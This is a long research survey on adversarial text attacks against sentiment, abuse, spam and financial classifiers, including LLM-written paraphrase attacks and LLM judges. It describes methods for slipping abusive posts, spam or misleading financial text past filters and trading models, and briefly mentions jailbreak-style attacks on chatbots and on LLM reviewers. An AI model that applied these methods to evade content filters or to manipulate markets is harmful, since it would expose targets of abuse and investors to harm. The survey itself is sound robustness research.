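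Longer texts make it easier to keep human predictions consistent but harder to maintain semantic similarity and fluency. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review to reverse its sentiment, then divided the number of positions both had changed by the number at least one had changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, but only 16.2% for the longest group, which had just over 300. In a short review, the sentiment depends on a few words, and both workers tend to find them. In a long one, it is spread across many sentences, so there are many ways to reverse it, and replacing one word rarely does.

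An attack on a long review is therefore less likely to change its sentiment. But it usually replaces more words, and each replacement can lose a detail or introduce an error. The sentence-encoder filter is also weaker on longer texts, so a long review can keep its sentiment after losing much of its content. A short review's sentiment is more likely to change, but when it doesn't, the meaning is often preserved too.

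### When the label should change but doesn't

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake, keeping their label when a small edit changes the one people would give. Wang, Ding and colleagues show that BERT makes this mistake too, using the same thriller. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" makes the phrase positive, but BERT still labels it negative.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets to find errors of this kind. A contrast set consists of an original text and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They made the edits by hand without consulting a classifier, to avoid biasing the sets toward one model's weaknesses.

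The researchers edited 488 IMDB test reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. Researchers who had not made the edits labeled a sample and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people. BERT labeled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews. For another 16%, it labeled the original correctly but gave the edited version the same label, although the sentiment had reversed.

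The reviews that crowd workers edited for Kaushik and colleagues caused the same problem, especially for weaker models. After training on 19,000 ordinary reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on edited ones. The classifier based on word counts fell from 87.8% to 60.9%. Some edits, such as putting "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, would be hard for any classifier that relies on individual words. Others were simple, such as raising a rating from 3 stars to 8. PWWS sometimes changes a rating in the same way and counts the result as an attack on the classifier.

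### Why resisting one error can increase the other

The two kinds of error are connected, according to Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied image classifiers, but their argument applies to any measure of how far apart two inputs are. They call such a measure aligned with human judgment if, for every input x,

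dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same correct label as x and x₂ has a different one. In other words, every input with the same label must be closer than any input with another label.

The Universal Sentence Encoder can rate a sentence with the opposite sentiment as more similar to the original than one with the same sentiment. Herel and colleagues found that it gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to the version with "bad" and 0.89 to the version with "tasty". Suppose a developer requires a classifier to keep its label whenever the changed text has a similarity of at least 0.88 to the original. A classifier that labels the original positive and follows this rule perfectly will also label "This movie is so bad" positive. Raising the minimum to 0.95 fixes this, but it also lets the classifier change its label for "tasty". No minimum score avoids both errors, because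 any score low enough to include "tasty" also includes "bad".

The same problem underlies Hauser and colleagues' objection to the strict thresholds in TFAdjusted.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a perfectly aligned measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone with such a measure could label a new review correctly every time by checking whether it was closer to a known positive review or a known negative one. An attacker with a perfect automatic filter for human prediction consistency would therefore have a perfect sentiment classifier, better than the one under attack.

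Their experiments used images of handwritten digits. Changing just 20 pixels can make people see a 5 instead of a 3, while a classifier trained to ignore small changes still labels the image a 3. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under changes up to a certain size. The researchers altered 50 images by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit people see. On automatically altered images that people had relabeled, under the same size limit, a classifier with no defense agreed with people 51% of the time, and five hardened classifiers agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

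### Does the trade-off hold for text?

The same logic applies to text because similarity scores for text are also misaligned. The evidence is mixed on whether defenses cause as much harm in practice.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked BERT in two ways. In the first, synonyms had to change its answer. In the second, a single antonym had to leave its answer unchanged, although the correct answer should usually be different. They compared several ways of training the classifier:

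| Training | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T, a form of adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER, with random synonym replacements | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| The paper's balanced method | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the classifier more vulnerable to antonym attacks. The effect was larger with RoBERTa, where antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T also reduced synonym attacks considerably, but with almost no change in antonym attacks for either model. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method and perhaps on how strongly it is applied.

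Part of SAFER's loss in accuracy may also come from its synonyms. Chen and colleagues took them from the nearest neighbors in GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings, which can place antonyms close together. If some of the chosen words were antonyms, training would have taught the classifier to ignore the difference between opposite meanings.

The tasks were chosen because one opposite word is likely to change the answer. That is less likely in a long review, where the rest of the text usually supports the original verdict. The most direct evidence on sentiment comes from Wang, Ding and colleagues, who trained BERT with FreeLB, a defense that adds small disturbances to the word embeddings during training. BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on the IMDB contrast set fell from 89.8% to 87.7%. For RoBERTa, the gain was 1.3 points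 and the loss 0.4. The contrast set has 488 reviews, so the losses amount to about ten reviews for BERT and two for RoBERTa, which is weak evidence that the trade-off affects sentiment classifiers much.

Text also offers a remedy that is harder to apply to images, because a dictionary of antonyms can supply many examples whose label should change. The balanced method in the table trains the classifier to represent a text and its synonym version similarly, and a text and its antonym version differently. It protected against both attacks better than ordinary training did, but protected against synonyms less well than SAFER. Wang, Ding and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training on pairs like these, which raised its accuracy by 0.8 points on the attacked IMDB reviews and by 0.9 points on the contrast set. Human edits had a larger effect on the second kind of error. When Kaushik and colleagues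 added 1,700 edited reviews to the 19,000 ordinary ones, BERT's accuracy on edited reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, with no loss on the originals, but they didn't test whether the classifier became harder to attack.

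## Can large language models write attacks that meet all three?

Word substitution attacks struggle partly because few words have a safe replacement. An attack that rewrites the whole sentence can avoid this problem. One early rewriting attack turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which fooled a sentiment classifier without using synonyms. Large language models have since made fluent rewriting easy, but it is less clear how often their rewrites keep the meaning.

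### Paraphrase attacks from 2018

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical form. The training data came from machine-translating the Czech half of a large Czech–English text collection into English, which gave over 50 million pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning.

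To attack a classifier, the researchers requested ten forms of each film-review sentence and filtered out rewrites that differed too much from the original. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier had labeled it correctly but got at least one rewrite wrong. The attack broke 41.8% of the sentences against an older neural network with 83.1% accuracy. Translating sentences into Czech and back, with no control over the form, broke 20.2%.

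Three crowd workers then labeled each of 100 altered sentences, and 77.1% of the labels matched the original. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement, since AdvGLUE's annotators labeled unaltered sentences from the same source correctly only 89.2% of the time. But the rewrites also lost content. For example, a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" became one that began "so he 's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops the first two adjectives and describes a man instead of the film.

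Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, required successful attacks to preserve a sentence's meaning. Their program paraphrased sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back. Three people attacked by hand each of 100 sentences that a simple sentiment classifier had labeled correctly, with ten attempts and immediate feedback. At least ten other people then rated how close in meaning each altered sentence was to its original, from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the classifier and its median rating was 4 or more.

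By this standard, the program succeeded in 26% of 300 comparisons and the human attackers in 25%. When people chose the closest match from the program's five best paraphrases, its success rate rose to 33%. The program's similarity score often ranked a good paraphrase in the top five but not first, so a quick human check found more successful attacks. The classifier was much simpler than BERT and was trained on reviews from a different source, so these rates are weak evidence about newer models.

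The same researchers also turned successful paraphrases into general rules. Changing "is" to "was" reversed 4% of the classifier's correct labels. For example, the classifier labeled "Ray Charles is legendary" positive and "Ray Charles was legendary" negative. Changing "movie" to "film" reversed 2%. Retraining on texts altered by 16 such rules cut the error rate on rule-altered sentences from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change in accuracy on unaltered sentences.

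### Scoring all the goals together

TextFooler picks the replacement that hurts the classifier most, provided that it passes the filters. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, combined fluency, similarity and misclassification in one score instead. The name stands for "rewrite and rollback", although the rollback step first appeared in the 2022 version of the paper. The attack repeats three steps:

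1. It hides three consecutive words at random and fills the gap with two, three or four words. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, and counter-fitted embeddings favor those that restore the missing meaning.
2. It scores the new version. If the score improves, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows.
3. After every ten rewrites, it looks at the versions that fool the classifier and undoes each single-word edit that the wrong label doesn't depend on.

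For an original text x and a rewritten text u, the score is

C(u) = 5 × min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 × min(sim(u, x) − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(g(u), 0)

Here ppl is perplexity, sim is the sentence-encoder similarity, and g(u) is the log probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the right one. No term can be above zero, so the best possible score is 0. A version that fools the classifier but has a perplexity 10% above the original's and a similarity of 0.93 scores −0.5 − 0.4 + 0, or −0.9. If the next rewrite scores −1.4, the attack keeps it with probability e^−0.5, or about 61%, so the search can pass through a worse version on the way to a better one.

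The table shows the results on MR. Every counted success had a similarity of at least 0.95, and two crowd workers rated each of 100 altered sentences per attack:

| Attack | Success against BERT | Same meaning (1 to 5) | Fluency (1 to 5) | Same label (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 26.0% | 3.30 | 3.49 | 0.92 |
| CLARE | 48.4% | 2.44 | 3.33 | 0.74 |
| R&R | 63.4% | 3.48 | 3.61 | 0.85 |

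R&R succeeded far more often than TextFooler at the same similarity, and workers rated its sentences slightly higher for meaning and fluency. In one example, it switched the classifier to positive on a review that later calls the film "pure junk" by changing "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list", an edit a reader would hardly notice.

Yet the average rating for meaning is between "not sure" and "agree", below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. TextFooler also kept the label more often. The score has no term for the label, because Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues assume that a similar sentence keeps its sentiment. Their label test was lenient, since it showed workers the original label and asked whether the sentence fitted it.

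### Attacks written by language models

The first attacks to use large language models followed earlier attacks in ranking words and then replacing them. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLM-Attack, which gets its replacements from the language model ChatGLM-Pro. The attack gives the model the whole sentence and requests 15 synonyms for one word that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. It also leaves names and pronouns alone and requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

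The researchers attacked BERT on 500 texts per dataset and reran two older attacks under the same constraints:

| | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

LLM-Attack succeeded less often than TextFooler on all three datasets, but the language model seems to have improved the quality of the altered texts. Two evaluators gave 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts the original label, compared with 90.2% of unaltered texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's. They suspected a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's.

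The sample was small. Each of these percentages matches a whole number of judgments out of 92, as if two people had each rated 46 texts. The lead over TextFooler on labels would then be ten judgments. The gap in suspicion would be 40, which is much harder to attribute to chance. *TF-Attack* (2024) instead uses a separate language model to choose which words to change, so the attack doesn't need the target classifier to rank them.

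Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, went further and had the target model write the attack on itself. Their method, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence and its correct label. The prompt then requests a new sentence that keeps the meaning but that the model would classify differently, and it specifies one of nine kinds of change. Some of them work much better than others, as these success rates against GPT-3.5 on SST-2 show:

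| Requested change | Instruction only | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Add a meaningless handle, such as "@fasuv3" | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Change the sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |
| Best result from all nine kinds | 56.0% | 75.2% |

Rewriting the sentence worked much better than swapping synonyms. Part of the gap comes from the rules, because word-level and character-level changes could affect at most 15% of the words. Paraphrases only had to meet a minimum BERTScore, which the researchers set at the average for AdvGLUE's sentences.

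So the 75.2% is based on sentences that passed an automatic filter, and some of them changed the meaning. One published example of a successful attack changed "really bad movies" to "really sad movies" by replacing a single letter. The original says that the film is fun only for people who enjoy bad films, but the new version doesn't say that the film is bad.

Results on other models raise the same doubt. The sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote against itself fooled two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, between 87% and 90% of the time, more often than they fooled GPT-3.5. Llama 2 also did worse than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, so it may be a weaker classifier. But the high rates could also arise if some of the rewrites reversed the sentiment, because a classifier that labeled those sentences correctly would be counted as fooled.

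Newer studies use language models to attack other kinds of classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* describes attacks on models that detect hate speech, toxic comments, spam and fake news. It also tests a defense in which GPT-4o paraphrases each incoming text before the target model labels it, which is meant to remove the wording that caused the error. Like the attacks, this defense assumes that a model can rewrite a text without changing its meaning.

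### How well do language models classify sentiment under attack?

A language model can act as a sentiment classifier if the prompt asks for a label. Guo and colleagues attacked three such models in their 2026 study of LBA: LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, two small open models from 2023, and a small version of GPT-4o from 2025. The attacks saw only the label and could submit 50 versions of an MR sentence or 200 of a Yelp review. The table compares the results with those for BERT under the same limits:

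| Target | MR: success | MR: words changed by LBA | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Small GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

The two open models were no more robust than BERT on the short sentences of MR, but all three language models were more robust than BERT on the longer Yelp reviews. GPT-4o mini was the most robust on both datasets. If its accuracy on unaltered texts matches GPT-4o's in the same study (91.5% on MR and 98.4% on Yelp), the attack would reduce it to about 26% on MR and 48% on Yelp.

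All the label-only attacks in the study begin by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, then use their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. They succeed on the same texts and differ only in the quality of the result. These success rates therefore measure how often random synonym replacement can change a model's label, and that step takes little account of meaning.

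Attacks also damage the text most when the target model is strongest. LBA's altered Yelp reviews had an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.93 when the target was BERT and 0.77 when it was the small GPT-4o. Changing 22% of the words in an average Yelp review means replacing about 34 words. Guo and colleagues had people and GPT-4o check the labels only of texts that had fooled BERT. The share of GPT-4o's errors that are real errors, rather than sensible labels for garbled reviews, is therefore unknown and probably lower than for BERT.

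All three target models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the figures don't show how well the attacks would work against those. A stronger model should be harder to fool without changing the text's sentiment, which makes it more important to have people check the attacks that still succeed.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to check the output of attacks because this is cheaper than recruiting people. The results are encouraging for human prediction consistency, since GPT-4o and the volunteers in the LBA study labeled different batches of altered texts correctly at similar rates.

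GPT-4o and human volunteers can have similar averages and still disagree on individual texts. On MR, GPT-4o gave 66.2% of LBA's sentences the original label, and the volunteers did so 70.4% of the time. If GPT-4o and a volunteer labeled the same sentences at those rates but made errors independently, their labels would match only 57% of the time (0.662 × 0.704 + 0.338 × 0.296). A useful test would have both label the same texts and measure how often they agree.

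The evidence on fluency is mixed. In the LLM-Attack study, GPT-4 and the two human evaluators compared the outputs of the three attacks. Both GPT-4 and the humans picked LLM-Attack's version as the most grammatical, easiest to understand and hardest to detect more than half the time. However, the judges had to choose the best of three altered texts, and a model may be able to do that without being able to tell whether any of them looks natural.

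Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, found a gap when they asked for absolute ratings. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rewrite English texts so that translation systems would do worse on them. The training rewarded lower estimated translation quality, along with grammar, similar length and similar meaning. The judge was an untrained copy of the same Llama model. Ten native German speakers with advanced English also rated a sample of 50 texts in three versions, with 300 ratings per version:

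| | Original | Rewrite before training | Rewrite after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, model judge (0 to 100) | 82.0 | 91.8 | 87.2 |
| Naturalness, people (1 to 100) | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Grammar errors per text, LanguageTool | 3.45 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Grammaticality, people (1 to 100) | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

The model judge rated both kinds of rewrite more natural than the originals, while people rated both less natural. People and models use a scale differently, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the reversed order matters because a study that relied on the model judge would conclude that the attack makes the text more natural.

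Zogaj and colleagues suggest that people are more sensitive than the model to nested clauses and unusual phrasing, even when the text has no explicit error. Alternatively, the model may rate wording like its own highly, since it both wrote and judged the texts. The study can't separate the two explanations. A stronger judge might do better, though GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in the suspicion study by Tonni and colleagues, where it rated an awkward TextFooler sentence as clearly human.

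None of these studies compares a language model's judgments of semantic similarity with people's. The LLM-Attack study has a measure called "meaning", but it records how easy a text is to understand rather than whether it means the same as the original.

### Does rewriting remove the conflict or move it?

Rewriting makes fluency much easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee it. In the translation study, people rated the trained model's rewrites only 2.6 points below the originals for grammaticality and 7.1 below for naturalness. Few word substitution attacks could change as much of a text with so little harm to its grammar.

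Semantic similarity becomes harder to control, because a similarity score has to allow for new wording. In an early version of their method, Zogaj and colleagues rewarded the model more as similarity to the original approached 1, and the model learned to change almost nothing. They then set a fixed threshold of 0.70. Passing rather than failing it raised the total reward by 0.8 points, but each 0.16 drop in estimated translation quality also added 0.8 points, up to a maximum of 2. A rewrite could therefore fail the similarity test and still earn a higher total reward than one that passed.

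The study's own example of a good rewrite changes the meaning of the original. The original text mocks a celebrity's "attempt to flog poshness to the little people", while the rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", so she is now mixing with ordinary people instead of selling them luxury. Both versions are scornful, so a sentiment classifier should label them the same.

Frias found that sentence encoders can also misjudge paraphrases, scoring a one-word change that reverses the meaning as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite that changes most of the words. Instructions don't reliably prevent changes in meaning either. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model paraphrased statements to fool a classifier that detects deception. The model's prompt set a minimum length,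 but the researchers discarded 52 of its 330 attack sequences because at least one rewrite was more than 20 words shorter than the original. A rewrite that much shorter has probably lost content.

Some attacks do keep the meaning fairly well. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) presents an attack that rewrites the abstracts of academic papers to influence language models that review them. Human annotators scored its abstracts about as high as ordinary paraphrases for both meaning and naturalness. They rated the output of PAIR, a method from research on bypassing chatbots' safety rules, as moderately natural but found that it didn't preserve the meaning. Both methods used language models, so the difference lies in how strictly each method preserves the original content. Abstracts also make stated claims that annotators can look for in the new version.

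A review's meaning depends more on tone, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose a language model rewrites "The staff ignored us for an hour" as "The staff gave us an hour to ourselves", and a classifier changes its label from negative to positive. The new sentence is fluent and arguably describes the same event, but some readers would take it as sarcasm and others as praise. With a word substitution, judges can look at the highlighted word and decide whether it is a fair synonym. This rewrite has no such word, so they have to decide what the reviewer meant.

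## When does an attacker need to meet all three?

The purpose of a text determines how much altered meaning or clumsy phrasing matters. Someone hiding an insult from a filter mainly needs readers to recognize the insult. A company that words an earnings report to suit trading software also needs accurate facts and good English. Researchers who use altered texts to test and train classifiers have other requirements.

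| Purpose | Human prediction consistency | Semantic similarity | Language fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | needed | only for the abusive part | not needed |
| Getting spam or false news past a filter | needed | for the offer or claim | helps to persuade readers |
| Skewing a tally of reviews | not needed if a plain fake review would do | not needed | enough to avoid removal |
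| Wording true financial news for a trading model | usually follows from the facts | needed for the facts | needed if investors read it |
| Measuring a classifier's robustness | needed | needed if nobody relabels the texts | depends on the claim |
| Making training data | needed | not needed if the label holds | disputed |

### Who reads the text, and do they mind?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that security research should start from what real attackers want and can do. Most of their examples involve images, video or sound, but the categories also fit text. They sort attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

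| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given item with changes nobody can detect | none found |
| a given item with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| anything that seems real to people | a harmless-sounding advertisement that gives a voice assistant a command |
| anything with the right content | spam, malware |
| anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

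The first row has no example because Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with undetectable changes, and found none. Subtle changes are easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't manage one may still succeed with an obvious change.

People who watch a pirated match want the attacker to succeed, so they tolerate odd cropping. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text. People who download an illegal copy of a document may know that someone has altered it, but they don't care as long as it keeps its meaning. The uploader therefore needs semantic similarity but doesn't need to avoid suspicion.

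Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker has to start from a particular item. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, with no original to resemble, whereas TextFooler always starts from an existing review. The attacker may also have an easier method, such as knocking over a stop sign instead of designing a sticker that makes self-driving cars misread it.

By the same reasoning, many attacks on sentiment classifiers are unnecessary. A restaurant owner who wants better ratings can post invented praise, which the classifier will correctly label positive. An attacker needs an adversarial text only when the classifier must label it differently from how people read it. Suppose a shop hides any review its classifier labels negative. A customer who wants to warn others needs a review that people read as a complaint but the classifier labels positive. The review should keep the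 details of the complaint, but a few odd words would do little harm.

### The case against imperceptible changes

Many researchers still treat subtlety as part of the definition of an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, requires changes that people can't easily notice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*, object that this confuses several uses of adversarial texts: exposing security risks, testing robustness, explaining a model's decisions and supplying training data. They limit their argument to security and don't count sentiment analysis as a security task.

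Chen, Gao and colleagues describe someone who wants to get hate speech past a filter with its message intact. The poster sees only whether the post goes through, has no expertise in language processing and can't make hundreds of attempts. The researchers therefore give first priority to fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries, and second priority to small changes and good English.

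They built a simple attack, ROCKET, around these priorities. It adds distracting words to a text, then randomly alters the original words until the label changes, for example by turning "foolish" into "foo lish" or "foo1ish". For abusive posts, it adds the word "peace" 180 times. The table compares ROCKET with other attacks on a BERT filter that returns only labels. Three annotators judged how much of the abusive meaning survived in 100 pairs of texts per attack, drawn from two datasets.

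| Attack | Success on abusive tweets | Queries per text | Abusive meaning kept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings, stronger setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET preserved the abuse almost perfectly and needed the fewest queries, but it added about 45 grammar errors per tweet. A language model still gave the altered tweets a perplexity 98% lower than the originals, which would normally indicate more fluent text. Chen, Gao and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that after a few repetitions of "peace", another "peace" is very easy to predict.

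Their case is strong for abusive posts, because the target of an insult will understand it however strange the post looks. It is weaker for texts that have to persuade strangers, and Chen, Gao and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. ROCKET adds "reuters" five times before a false news article and 30 times after it, and "up" three times before a fake product review and eight times after it. Annotators gave the altered reviews 1.78 out of 2 for preserving the original deception, but nobody tested whether shoppers would believe the reviews.

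*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* gives a more plausible example, in which the attacker edits a false news story about a fire at a Ukrainian power plant so that radioactive dust is "coming" instead of "approaching". Readers would find the new version just as alarming and would have no reason to suspect a change, so this attacker benefits from meeting all three criteria.

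### When a success is only a changed text

An attacker who can accept less fluent text still needs human prediction consistency. BERT-Attack's average in the table is 0.35, and each text received a final score of 0, 1 or 2, so at least 65 of the 100 texts scored 0. Most of the posts that got past the filter were therefore no longer abusive, and the filter was right to let them through.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, makes the same point about sentiment analysis, that an example has no purpose if the change alters the correct answer as well as the classifier's. It also says that practical attacks should be hard to notice, partly because grammar-checking software can catch invalid words. Chen, Gao and colleagues disagree, but they too rank preserving the harmful meaning as a first priority. The dispute is therefore mainly about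 fluency and the size of the changes.

The harmful meaning of a text is only part of its full meaning. If an attack changes the time or place mentioned in an abusive post, the abuse can still reach its target. In a product review, the equivalent of the harmful meaning might be that the reviewer disliked the product. A test that checks only whether the harmful part is preserved therefore accepts texts that would fail the semantic similarity criterion.

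### Financial news and trading models

Attackers have a clearer motive when trading software uses a sentiment classifier, because a wrong label can directly affect a trade. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. The data covered 88 stocks between 2014 and 2016.

An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so they pick a relevant tweet, change one word and post the result as a quote tweet. The model then reads both versions. In one example, a tweet about the mining company BHP said that details were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the model's prediction from up to down.

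With one tweet and one word changed per prediction, the better of two search methods succeeded on 16.4% to 19.7% of the models' correct predictions, depending on the model. Random changes succeeded on 4.5% to 11.9%. In a simulation of about two years, an investor who followed one of the models ended with 75% of the starting money without the attack and 43% with it.

The strategy was already losing money, and the extra loss built up over a long series of tweets. Xie and colleagues measured the attack's success only on predictions that turned out to be correct. A real attacker couldn't know in advance which those were, and reversing a wrong prediction would help the investor. If the simulation also attacked only correct predictions, it overstates the damage.

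Xie and colleagues expect such tweets to get past human checks, but they measured the attack's success rate, the models' accuracy and trading results, not readers' judgments. Their example is poor evidence for the claim, since "exercised in on Tuesday" isn't grammatical. That may not matter much to this attacker, because the tweet is meant for a program. It has to look relevant enough for the program to collect it and harmless enough to stay online.

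An attacker could also post a false report. Xie and colleagues recall that in 2013 a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and stocks lost $136 billion within 60 seconds. A news agency can deny such a report, but it would find little to deny in a slightly garbled copy of a true tweet. Gilmer and colleagues have this kind of advantage in mind when they say that a subtle attack may last longer.

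Companies have a different motive, because they write the texts that trading programs read. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, notes that companies are already adapting their disclosures to suit AI readers. He used the language model GPT-3 to reword sentences from financial news. The attack succeeded against methods that look for words on fixed lists for close to 99% of negative sentences, since a program that counts words like "loss" will miss bad news phrased without them. Models such as BERT, which consider context, remained robust. The 99% measures only how often the program's answer changed, not whether investors would find the new sentences equally negative.

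The BERT-type models did not remain robust to later attacks. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to reword sentences and attack models built for finance, including FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. The attack uses embedding similarity to keep the meaning close to the original. This check is automatic, so it can make the same errors as other similarity scores.

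A company rewording its financial reports would need to meet all three criteria, because investors and regulators read the reports and an inaccurate one could bring legal trouble. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a blog post by tommijohnsen about this work, gives the example of a company whose operating profit "rose 10 percent" to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million. The reworded sentence says that the profit "increased" and gives the same two amounts. A reader can still work out the 10% from the figures, so the sentence meets all three criteria.

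### Measuring robustness

A developer who wants to know how often a classifier fails needs altered texts with known correct labels. Requiring semantic similarity is mainly a way to avoid paying people to relabel the texts, since the original label should still apply if the meaning is unchanged. If people relabel the texts, the meaning can change freely, as it does in contrast sets.

Whether adversarial text needs to be fluent depends on what the developer wants to find out. Testing how a classifier handles ordinary customers' reviews requires text that customers might write, so a failure on "they does a ok operating" is weak evidence. If the developer wants to know whether a determined attacker can get past a filter, any text that people would still label the same way is a valid test. Chen, Gao and colleagues still see value in synonym attacks for testing how models handle unusual input,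 if researchers craft the texts properly.

A robustness test can also require that the correct label change. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, used two language-model agents to build such a test. The first selects sentences that name a company or other financial entity, give a figure and have a clear sentiment. The second replaces a key term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and leaves numbers and names unchanged. The attack succeeds if FinBERT keeps its original label, which it did for 90.85% of the eligible sentences.

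This test requires human prediction consistency to fail, since FinBERT has made a mistake only if people would now choose a different label. Replacing "profit" with "loss" in a sentence about rising profit clearly changes the label people would choose. Replacing "revenue" with "cost", another planned swap, is less certain to do so, because a sentence that merely states a company's costs may be neutral. Unless people label the new sentences, the 90.85% is only as reliable as the assumption that every swap reversed the sentiment.

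### Adversarial training

Developers can also add altered texts to a classifier's training data, in the hope that it will learn to resist similar attacks. In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues collected TextFooler's successful attacks on the MR training sentences, gave each altered sentence its original's label, and trained BERT again on the combined data. They then attacked the new classifier:

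| | Before | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy on MR | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of words the attack changed | 16.7% | 21.0% |

The classifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the attack still succeeded on most sentences. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found no significant gain, averaged over five training runs, from examples generated by either TextFooler or TFAdjusted, their stricter version.

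Jin and colleagues saw a gain of 7.2 points on 1,000 test sentences. That is more than four times its standard error, so chance in the choice of sentences can't easily explain it, but the variation that Morris and colleagues saw between training runs could.

Wrong labels are another possible problem. In one of ten randomly chosen attacks on MR that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals that are subtle" to "terribly jointed portrayals that are inconspicuous". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new words. If a developer adds this sentence to the training data as positive, training penalizes the classifier for a correct prediction and teaches it to associate "terribly" with praise.

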